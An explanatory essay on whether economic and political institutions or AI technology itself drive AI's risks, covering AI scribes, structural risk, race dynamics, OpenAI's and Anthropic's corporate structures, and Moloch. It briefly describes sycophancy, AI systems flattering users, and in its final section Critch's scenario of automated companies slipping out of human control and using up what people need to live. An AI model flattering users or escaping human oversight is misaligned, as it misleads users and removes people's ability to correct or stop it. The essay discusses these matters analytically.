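# Do economic and political institutions or the technology itself drive the risks of AI?

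## What the disagreement is about

People who think artificial intelligence could do serious harm disagree about where the danger comes from. Some blame the institutions around the technology: profit-seeking companies, weak government regulation, and rivalry between firms and between states. Others blame the technology itself, which they think would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Changing who owns, funds and polices AI should make it a good deal safer if the institutions are at fault, but if the technology is at fault, even a public laboratory with no shareholders would face much the same problems.

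In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders describe a hypothetical AI assistant for a doctor, an example both sides can claim. The assistant might free the doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the managers of the practice might give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders hold that market incentives, not the technology, determine which of these happens.

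That seems half right. Ambient scribes, a modest version of the assistant, already listen to consultations and draft the notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that scribes at five American health systems were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and half an extra visit a week. A reduction that small would not let even ruthless managers dismiss four doctors in five. The bad outcome requires a machine that can do most of a doctor's job, and whether such a machine exists depends on the technology.

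There is some small-scale evidence for the good outcome. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan (2026) reports that nine clinicians in Singapore kept eye contact with patients for 77% of the consultation with a scribe and 70% without one. Their consultations got no shorter. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) also found no time saving across 2.3 million scribe-assisted visits in a Spanish hospital network. Visits averaged 15.01 minutes with the scribe and 14.65 without. Market incentives don't always favour layoffs either. KFF Health News reports that some American employers buy scribes to keep their doctors happy, because recruiting a replacement is expensive.

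### The words in dispute

An institution here means any lasting organisation or set of rules that shapes what people do. Companies, courts and markets are institutions, and so is the formula an insurer uses to pay a hospital. Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most firms and equipment, hire people for wages and produce for profit. Neoliberalism is the policy programme of deregulation, privatisation and reliance on markets that has been dominant since about 1980. Britain in 1960 was capitalist but not neoliberal, since the state ran the coal mines and the railways. Someone who blames neoliberalism for AI's risks might settle for a strong regulator, while someone who blames capitalism will probably want to change who owns the companies.

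Writers switch easily between "capitalism" and "neoliberalism". Walter (2026), in *The problem is not AI*, blames "AI under Capitalism" and mentions fifty years of neoliberalism a line later. He also shows how old the dispute is by quoting Karl Marx on the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Marx thought workers took time to learn to "distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital".

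An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. Safety work on AI produces such a benefit. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of 272 experts, that when a developer slows down to make its system safer, it alone bears the competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

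The developers at the centre of the argument are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. What counts as frontier AI changes as systems improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international contributors, defines it by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of computing power.

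Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a wider definition, in which the relevant intentions and values may be those of users, a community or society as a whole. Suppose a company builds an AI scribe to look for every billable diagnosis because hospitals will pay for that. The scribe is aligned in the narrow sense because it does what its developer intended. One could call it misaligned in the wider sense, but that would make it harder to distinguish a business plan from a technical fault.

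Alignment does not guarantee safety. The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligning an AI may make it easier to misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for bad users too, unless something else stops it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms that arise when an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is when someone causes harm by using AI unethically, for instance by faking a video of a politician. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, meaning the system that failed or the person who abused it, although the causes often go back much further.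 They added a third perspective, structure, by which they meant the environment and incentives within which people make decisions about a technology.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is correct, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as their builders intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped states find each other's hidden missiles, even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

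Structure also influences technology. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. People who classify the crash as an accident will call for better engineers or sensors and overlook these pressures.

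The third category has since come into wider use, though its meaning has changed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. It leaves these risks out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. This is a sensible division of labour for a technical team, but it means the plan does not address much of what critics of the industry complain about.

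Grey and Segerie (2025) classify risks differently in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They count mass unemployment and concentrated power as "systemic" risks, but treat competitive pressure and corporate indifference as amplifiers that make every kind of risk worse, including misalignment. This is closer to the original idea of structure as a way of looking at any risk, which Whittlestone and a colleague stress in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The Uber crash, for example, can both be an accident and have structural causes.

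The word "structural" can also cause confusion about blame. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, said that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Many critics of capitalism would reject that reading. They think the system pushes companies towards harmful choices, but they still blame the companies for making them.

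### Four different harms

People disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Critics of capitalism most readily raise job loss. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls AI "a machine for shifting income and power from labor to capital". An earlier Jacobin opinion piece, *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism* (2023), argues that the same technology that threatens workers with poverty could, without capitalism, free them from drudgery. In this argument, the AI works perfectly well, and the harm depends on who gets the savings. It is uncertain how large that harm will be. On evidence up to December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

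Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, merely by amplifying the existing concentration of capital. He thinks this risk deserves more attention because it could happen without a malfunction or malicious intent.

Manipulation, which means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve some goal without their full awareness, is harder to assign to a single cause. It is misuse if the goal is a fraudster's, commerce if it is an advertiser's, and misalignment if the system acquired the goal in training and nobody chose it. Almost everyone in the debate can therefore cite manipulation as evidence for their view.

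Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Sharing the profits does not address this risk. If a workers' cooperative trained a system it could not control, common ownership would not make the system safe, although competition might still explain why the cooperative had rushed.

A person who blames capitalism for the risk of layoffs and a person who blames the technology for the risk of losing control of AI could both be right, because they are describing different harms. Schneier and Sanders argue that gaps in existing political and economic systems steer AI more than anything else does, but they hardly discuss loss of control. Specialists also disagree on which harm to worry about. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name three top concerns for the next five years, the most common choice was weapons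 and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%.

### The four positions

According to the economic-system account, capitalism, or its neoliberal form, is the main source of AI risk. Schneier and Sanders quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who put it this way in 2021: "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

According to the rivalry account, the risks of AI come from competition between developers or between states, which would do damage under any economic system. Game theorists have modelled its central mechanism, race dynamics, in which developers take more risk because they fear a rival will get ahead. These first two positions are the structural accounts.

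According to the technology account, the risk lies mainly in what advanced AI is and how developers make it, whoever they are. Proponents of the market account dispute the premise that profit and safety conflict, arguing that competition, customers and the threat of lawsuits push developers towards safety.

Few people need to choose just one explanation. Someone might think that the economic system drives AI's risks to wages and that the technology itself drives the risk of losing control of AI, which is a good reason to ask about one harm at a time.

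### Changing one thing at a time

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished their three perspectives on AI risk by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. From the accident perspective, the engineer should be more careful or more competent. From the misuse perspective, the malicious user should have less reason to do harm or less access to the technology. The structural perspective starts from situations in which changing any one person would barely affect the risk. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

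We can test the larger dispute the same way, by asking how much the risk would change if the institutions changed but the technology stayed the same, and vice versa. If the economic-system account is right, putting the labs under public ownership should lower the risk a good deal even with the same models. On the rivalry account, public ownership would help little if two publicly owned labs in hostile countries were still racing. On the technology account, a single cautious developer with no rivals would still face most of the danger.

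American health care provides something close to the first half of the test, because scribes can be compared under two payment systems. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, make that comparison. Under fee-for-service, insurers pay for each visit and pay more for a complicated one, so fuller notes help a doctor justify a higher charge. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private health plan a sum per member, which rises with the illnesses on that member's record. There the scribe brings in money by catching every diagnosis, and the doctor gains only if the plan shares it. So the same tool could raise premiums for employers and workers under fee-for-service and make taxpayers overpay under Medicare Advantage. Dai and colleagues reason mostly from the payment rules and do not measure the two systems side by side.

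The University of California, San Francisco, offered its doctors AI scribes without requiring them to see more patients. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found that doctors who adopted the scribes still had 0.80 more visits a week than those who didn't. A clinic that required more visits would presumably get more, but the study didn't include one.

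The second half of the test keeps the managers and the payment formula the same but replaces the scribe with a system that can take a history, diagnose and prescribe. Managers could then dismiss four doctors in five, which they could not do before, so the risk has risen although no institution has changed. A rule capping the number of patients per doctor would probably lower it again. Similarly, in the Uber crash, the brake would probably have stayed on either if the engineers had felt less pressure or if it had worked well enough that nobody wanted it off. In cases like these, changing either the institutions or the technology changes the risk, so the test cannot assign each a percentage of the blame.

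Nobody can run either half of this test for the gravest harms, so the evidence is indirect. In the closest thing to a large-scale version, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as one causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as before and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

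| Source of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Taken at face value, the experts' estimates imply that better conduct by institutions would remove more than half of the danger from competition and somewhat less than half of the danger from capabilities. Some experts attribute the remaining danger to the technology and others to institutions. One wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as systems scale up, which makes them hard to predict and control. Another wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

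The numbers are limited evidence. They record the experts' beliefs, and the panel had only a one-sentence description of the second scenario, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another a strict licensing regime. That scenario also doesn't fully separate institutions from technology, because a company's "efforts" could include building a safer system. Finally, neither scenario included a different economic system, which is the change that would matter most according to the economic-system account.

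## The case that the economic system is the cause

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has proposed the comparison that the survey left out. His remark about fears of AI being fears of capitalism comes from a podcast interview that Kottke excerpted in *Ted Chiang* (2021). In the same answer, he asked how much people would fear a new technology if the whole world ran on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought they would fear it much less. In his view, people mostly fear that companies will use the technology to cut costs by laying them off, and nothing about the technology itself requires that. He granted that a strong safety net would not make every technology harmless.

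Chiang (2023), in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, compared AI to the management consultancy that companies hire when they want to cut costs. His doomsday scenario is corporations using AI to ruin the environment and the working class for the sake of their shareholders, rather than the famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole planet into them. According to NAB Amplify, he doubts that AI will develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off. His argument depends heavily on that doubt, because a Danish safety net would do nothing about loss of control.

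Other writers have tried to explain how the pursuit of profit makes AI more dangerous, and the evidence for some of their explanations is much better than for others.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a Jacobin cover story on the risk of human extinction from AI, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argues that profit-maximising companies will keep imposing risks on people who never agreed to bear them.

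This could lead a rational company to gamble. To use invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $50 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the gain, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But the company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $2 trillion, their expected loss is only $20 billion, even if the courts would take everything the company has, so the owners come out $30 billion ahead on average.

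The same reasoning implies that companies will spend too little on safety. Lovely reports that corporations invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while an estimate from September 2022 found only 400 full-time AI safety researchers. Those figures are old and compare dollars with people. More usefully, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Nobody knows what the right share would be, but Anthropic also told investors that the returns on safety work are unclear, as one would expect if most of the benefit goes to other people.

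### Investors' demand for growth

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. To earn a profit on that money, the labs will have to stay ahead of competitors, and they need to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that this pressure reaches even people who don't care much about money. The labs' leaders typically believe that AI will make money unnecessary, the developer said, so they seek profit mainly to raise funds, but their investors then push for more profit.

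In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the New York Times, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2023) predicted that AI companies would offer cheap services until public agencies depended on them, then raise prices sharply. He pointed to Uber, whose investors absorbed billions in losses to keep fares low while the company pitched itself to cities as a substitute for public transport. When the investors wanted returns, fares went up, and people who had come to rely on Uber were stuck.

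The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that fees for AI were indeed rising by October 2026. Corporate customers had begun to cut back in response, so they were not trapped in the way Morozov feared. But a city that had handed its welfare office to an AI company might find it much harder to cut back.

### Replacing workers

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, argues that these companies mainly sell the replacement of labour. Wages are among any employer's largest expenses, so employers will pay more for a tool that reduces headcount than for one that only helps staff. Investors also reward the promise of layoffs. When one technology company dismissed 40% of its employees in early 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI, its share price rose by nearly 25%.

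Butterick borrows a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester. It worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Neither malfunction nor malice caused these losses. The case complicates the argument for public ownership, though, because the harvester came from a public university and still drove small growers out of business once it reached the market.

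He fears the same process could undermine democracy. Workers have political leverage because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. Income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of American federal revenue in 2023. If AI took most people's jobs, they would lose both kinds of leverage and might come to depend on AI companies for basic goods. The First Amendment forbids the government to stop someone's unemployment benefit because she criticised it, but would not prevent a private company from withdrawing free services from its critics.

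All of this requires mass unemployment, which has not happened. Butterick uses 30% as his example, and one company's share price is weak evidence that unemployment will get that high. But according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that AI may disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did.

The same mechanism might contribute to loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would end up without humans in it, because humans are inefficient at making money. Companies that hand more decisions to AI systems would outcompete companies that keep people in charge. This could happen even if nobody wanted it and no AI had hostile goals. But AI systems would have to be capable of running companies, so the economic system could not produce this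 result alone.

### Lobbying and deregulation

Regulation is the usual remedy when businesses harm outsiders, so anyone who blames the economic system has to explain why governments don't regulate. Butterick cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a shared interest can undermine stable societies. A few AI companies gain a great deal from loose rules, while the harms are spread thinly over everyone else, so each person has less reason to organise.

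A 2023 essay in The Nation accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of playing both sides. He threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over its planned AI law, while proposing a system in which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which Lovely called the most significant AI safety legislation in the United States. Writing in Jacobin, Lovely blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The industry did lobby against it, but it is hard to know whether he would have signed it otherwise.

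Lobbying may not be the main reason for weak federal regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the American government the "chief enabler" of its AI companies under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It says the government uses investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push those companies ahead of their competitors. Mills quotes Trump on why he won't slow AI down: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Lobbyists don't need to persuade a president who already thinks this way, so the federal evidence supports the rivalry account at least as well as the lobbying one.

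### How OpenAI came to need investors

Lovely points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began as independent organisations with a mission. All three then took money from much larger companies, and Google bought DeepMind outright. DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017 because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions, but they stayed after Google responded by raising their pay and stock awards.

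OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman explained in 2021 that its founders had been nervous about the incentive for unlimited profit, which he thought nobody should want for very powerful AI systems. In 2019 OpenAI compromised by creating a for-profit arm that limited what investors could earn. Early backers could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In the This Is Hell! interview *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely objected that no mechanism existed to ensure that the nonprofit would share the surplus with the world.

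By the end of 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and held 49% of its for-profit arm. The nonprofit's board still had legal control and a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, and the vast majority of them had threatened to accept unless he returned. Many had money at stake, since the firing disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

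Altman's return to OpenAI after the board fired him is the best single piece of evidence that capital overrides a safety mission. Microsoft had no board seat and did not need one, because it could hire away OpenAI's staff. But the dispute was not simply between profit and safety. Lovely reports that the directors acted mainly because they had stopped trusting Altman, and that no immediate safety concern drove the decision. The staff may also have been loyal to a popular chief executive.

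In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public mission against the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit kept control, but investors now hold ordinary shares instead of stakes with capped returns. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who said that if the new structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, they would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the agreement. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. Altman then signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This suggests that investors' demands do not determine everything.

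### Anthropic's share offering

Researchers who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried to protect it from this kind of pressure. It was a public benefit corporation from the start and later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold a special class of shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the aim was to commit the company to safety while allowing profits for investors.

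Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the offering at about $81 billion. Buyers got very little power, because the seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the trust can elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Investors can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders, so the simplest version of the argument, in which shareholders vote to put profit before safety, does not apply to Anthropic.

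Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $500 billion on chips and data centres by the Los Angeles Times's count, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. It must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. Under its agreement with SpaceX's AI subsidiary alone, it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity arrived. That is slightly more than its entire revenue in the 12 months to September 2026. Revenue was growing quickly and reached $16.8 billion in the last three of those months, so the company could probably afford this, but it had to keep growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reports the company's warning to investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default, because its costs are mostly fixed while its income depends on how much customers use.

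This seems to explain how capital constrains a safety-minded lab better than the usual story about greedy shareholders does. Founders with complete voting control still have to pay for computing, and a long pause would make that harder. But Anthropic could afford some delay. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131 billion. He reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too, and as expecting to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. Investors' impatience may make these worries about competitors worse, but a lab without investors could share them.

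### The cost of the technology

One objection is that OpenAI sought investors because frontier AI is expensive, not because of capitalism. Lovely himself reports that the computing power used to train AI models has grown about a hundred-millionfold since 2010. Larger training runs produced better models, which is a fact about the technology. If a few million dollars had been enough to stay at the frontier, OpenAI could have remained a nonprofit funded by donations. A government laboratory would need the same chips and electricity.

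Schneier and Sanders reply that AI doesn't require developers to constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale. Companies choose to do that, and smaller models exist, including a publicly funded one from Switzerland. They are right, but this doesn't help a lab that wants to study or influence the most capable systems, because a lab that stops scaling soon falls behind the frontier. This may be why every frontier lab with a safety mission seems to have taken large sums from investors, since any that refused the money would no longer be a frontier lab.

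The cost of frontier AI also depends partly on the market. The Los Angeles Times attributes Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts in part to intense competition for computing resources. The technology makes frontier AI expensive, competition among buyers makes it more expensive, and private finance determines whom the labs have to repay. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, linked the expense to private finance when he wrote in 2022 that AI's need for so much capital was anti-democratic, because capitalism built on economies of scale is anti-democratic. Public funding would remove the need to earn a return on this spending, though it would not reduce the cost.

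### Capitalism, neoliberalism or concentrated ownership

Some critics blame concentrated ownership, which has different implications from blaming neoliberalism or capitalism. The broadest claim is that capitalism itself makes AI dangerous. The essay in The Nation comes closest to saying this when it argues that the technology industry's habits of seeking profit and shifting costs onto others cannot simply be regulated away. If that is right, strict regulation within capitalism should fail because companies will weaken or evade the rules, and Denmark should eventually have much the same trouble as the United States. Commercial aviation is evidence against this claim, because airlines seek profit and strict rules have still made flying very safe. But aviation regulators learned from one crash after another, which would not work for a disaster that nobody survived.

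People who blame neoliberalism should expect regulation, taxation and a decent safety net to be enough. Chiang belongs in this group despite his slogan, since Denmark is a capitalist country. So do Schneier and Sanders, who want companies to pay for the environmental damage they cause, profits to be taxed more, and directors to have duties to more than just the majority shareholders. Some of Butterick's evidence fits the case against neoliberalism better than it fits his title, *Extinction-level capitalism*. By his figures, American productivity grew by 96.7% between 1948 and 1973 and wages by 91.3%. Since 1973 productivity has grown by 74.4% and wages by only 9.2%. The United States was capitalist throughout, so capitalism alone can't explain the change. Neoliberalism is a more plausible cause, although the gap began to open several years before the usual date for its rise.

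Morozov blames neoliberalism by name. He criticizes the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, is inevitable and, if safe, good for everyone. He thinks this belief reinforces three neoliberal biases: that private companies outperform public bodies, that adapting to problems is better than solving them, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns. As an example of adaptation, he describes a venture that rewarded Chicago commuters for avoiding the subway at busy times, even though the city could have put more money into the subway instead. In his view, even a perfectly safe AGI would encourage more adaptation of this kind.

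Walter Donway, writing for Econlib (2023), replies as an economic liberal that Morozov judges an entire economic system by a handful of recent start-ups. He says Morozov ignores private companies' record in transport, food, medicine and housing, which they transformed rather than helping people put up with existing problems. Morozov counts the 2008 financial crisis among neoliberalism's harms, but Donway blames it on cheap money and government-sponsored mortgage buyers rather than free markets. He also argues that in a free market an AI company can offer its products to a public institution but cannot force it to take them.

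The complaint about Morozov's examples is fair. Uber and Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, don't tell us much about markets in general. The point about voluntary exchange partly answers Morozov's worry about dependence, since a city that signs a bad contract has made its own mistake. It doesn't answer Lovely's worry, because someone killed by an engineered virus had no contract with the company whose AI helped to design it. Donway also takes Silicon Valley's reputation for cosy relationships with politicians as a sign that AI developers aren't especially neoliberal, but critics on the left call those same relationships neoliberalism.

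If the real problem is concentrated ownership, any small group that controls powerful AI is a concern, including a government. Rules that leave ownership alone should then help only partly, and nationalisation could make things worse. Butterick supports this view by comparing AI with oil. He argues that concentrated oil wealth encourages autocracy, and one of his main examples is Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez consolidated his power by taking control of the oil company, which the state already owned. Butterick also expects AI to hurt most owners of capital. If a firm replaces its experts with a vendor's AI, its competitors can buy the same output from that vendor, so the profit will tend to go to the vendor.

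In *Democratising Risk*, the existential-risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that it is highly risky to give a tiny minority, including scholars of existential risk and their wealthy funders, privileged influence over the fate of the species.

Anthropic's share structure, which lets seven founders outvote everyone else, is a safeguard if the danger is pressure from investors but part of the problem if the danger is concentrated control. Similarly, breaking up the labs would spread power more widely but might also create more competitors in a race.

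### Sorting technology problems from capitalism problems

Schneier and Sanders try most explicitly to decide which problems belong to the economic system. They call it a technological problem when AI systems mix up facts or fall for simple tricks. They blame capitalism's incentives for unfair energy costs, environmental damage and the taking of publishers' content. They argue that society's choices about the technology are independent of its choices about the system around it.

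Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, doesn't fit this scheme. Schneier and Sanders list it as technological, along with answering confidently without evidence. But they also write that developers choose to train models that please users with flattery and the appearance of competence. If so, the obvious reason for a company that wants to keep its subscribers is commercial. By their own account, then, sycophancy looks like a capitalism problem at least as much as the energy bill does.

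Schneier and Sanders could defend the classification by saying that it sorts problems by their remedy. An engineer can make a model less sycophantic by changing its training, but no engineer can decide who should pay for a power station. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not tell us what caused the problems. It also fits energy badly, since they concede that improving efficiency is a serious technical challenge.

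This confusion affects Schneier and Sanders's policy advice. Most of the reforms they recommend concern taxes, corporate power and environmental costs, and would do little to stop chatbots from flattering users. Wider duties for company directors might help somewhat. Government screening of frontier models before release could test for sycophancy directly, but they reject screening because, they argue, it neglects the larger social problems behind AI.

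## The case that rivalry is the cause under any economic system

Anthropic's founders can outvote all of their shareholders, but they still seem unwilling to slow down unless their competitors do too. Proponents of the rivalry account think this problem is much older and more widespread than capitalism. In their view, anyone in a hard enough competition, whether a company, an army or a university laboratory, has to give up whatever puts them at a disadvantage.

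### Competition against everyone's wishes

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known version of the argument, *Meditations on Moloch*, in 2014. He imagines rats that reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. One group then gives up art to forage more, and fewer of its members starve. After a few generations no rat makes art, although none of them ever disliked it.

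Alexander sees the same pattern in a clothing manufacturer who would like to raise wages but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals, and in countries that would rather not pay for armies but fear their neighbours. Each gives up something valuable for an advantage that disappears once everyone else does the same. Many commentators take Moloch, a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to stand for capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of what Moloch represents but doesn't quite fit. His examples include arms races and cancer cells, which can arise without capitalism.

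He thinks competition hasn't already made life unbearable because of spare resources, physical limits on how ruthless anyone can be, the need for companies to please customers and politicians to please voters, and coordination through laws and customs. He fears that technology will weaken all of these except coordination. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee. If he is right, the same rivalry does more damage as machines improve, so the technology affects the risks even if rivalry is their cause.

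The blog Nintil replied that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would do most of what is needed for niceness to win. A little unselfishness should help most among competitors who can survive losing some ground. Starving rats can't, but Anthropic has cash reserves, which make it more like the rats that had just landed and had plenty to eat.

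### Why societies adopt technologies they didn't want

Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective on AI risk, had already worked on an older form of this question. Historians of technology disagree about how much people choose their technologies. Scholars such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul wrote as if technology had its own direction and people merely served it. Later scholars studied how particular inventions came about, found that people had made decisions based on their interests and ideas, and dismissed the earlier view as "technological determinism".

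In 2015, Dafoe proposed a way to reconcile the two views, which he explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that people in one workshop or city can choose whether to use a technology, but that over centuries, groups that reject a useful technology tend to lose land and money to groups that adopt it. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology "merely opens the door" and forces nobody to adopt it. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition forces them to.

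His main case is Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited its technological development for centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships and forced the country to open itself to trade. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors began to industrialise. Japan was not capitalist when Perry arrived, so the case suggests that rivalry can override the choices of a non-capitalist society. But the Americans had come largely for commercial reasons, so capitalism may have been the cause of the expedition.

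Dafoe concedes that this mechanism is hard to observe. Wars are rare, and most of the pressure comes from people who expect to lose and adapt in advance. He admits that one could just as well say an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness drives them. This matters for AI because no country has yet lost a war for lack of a frontier model, so politicians and executives who say they can't slow down are acting on a forecast that could be wrong.

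### How competition could push people out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful groups have advanced AI. In his story, technology companies sell software that automates management, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies replace nearly all their workers and begin to trade mainly with each other, because they can make deals faster. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need to live.

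Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with loose rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or become insignificant. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even though people swap places at the front and some wander off briefly before catching up. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough. Someone would also have to reduce the competitive pressure to produce.

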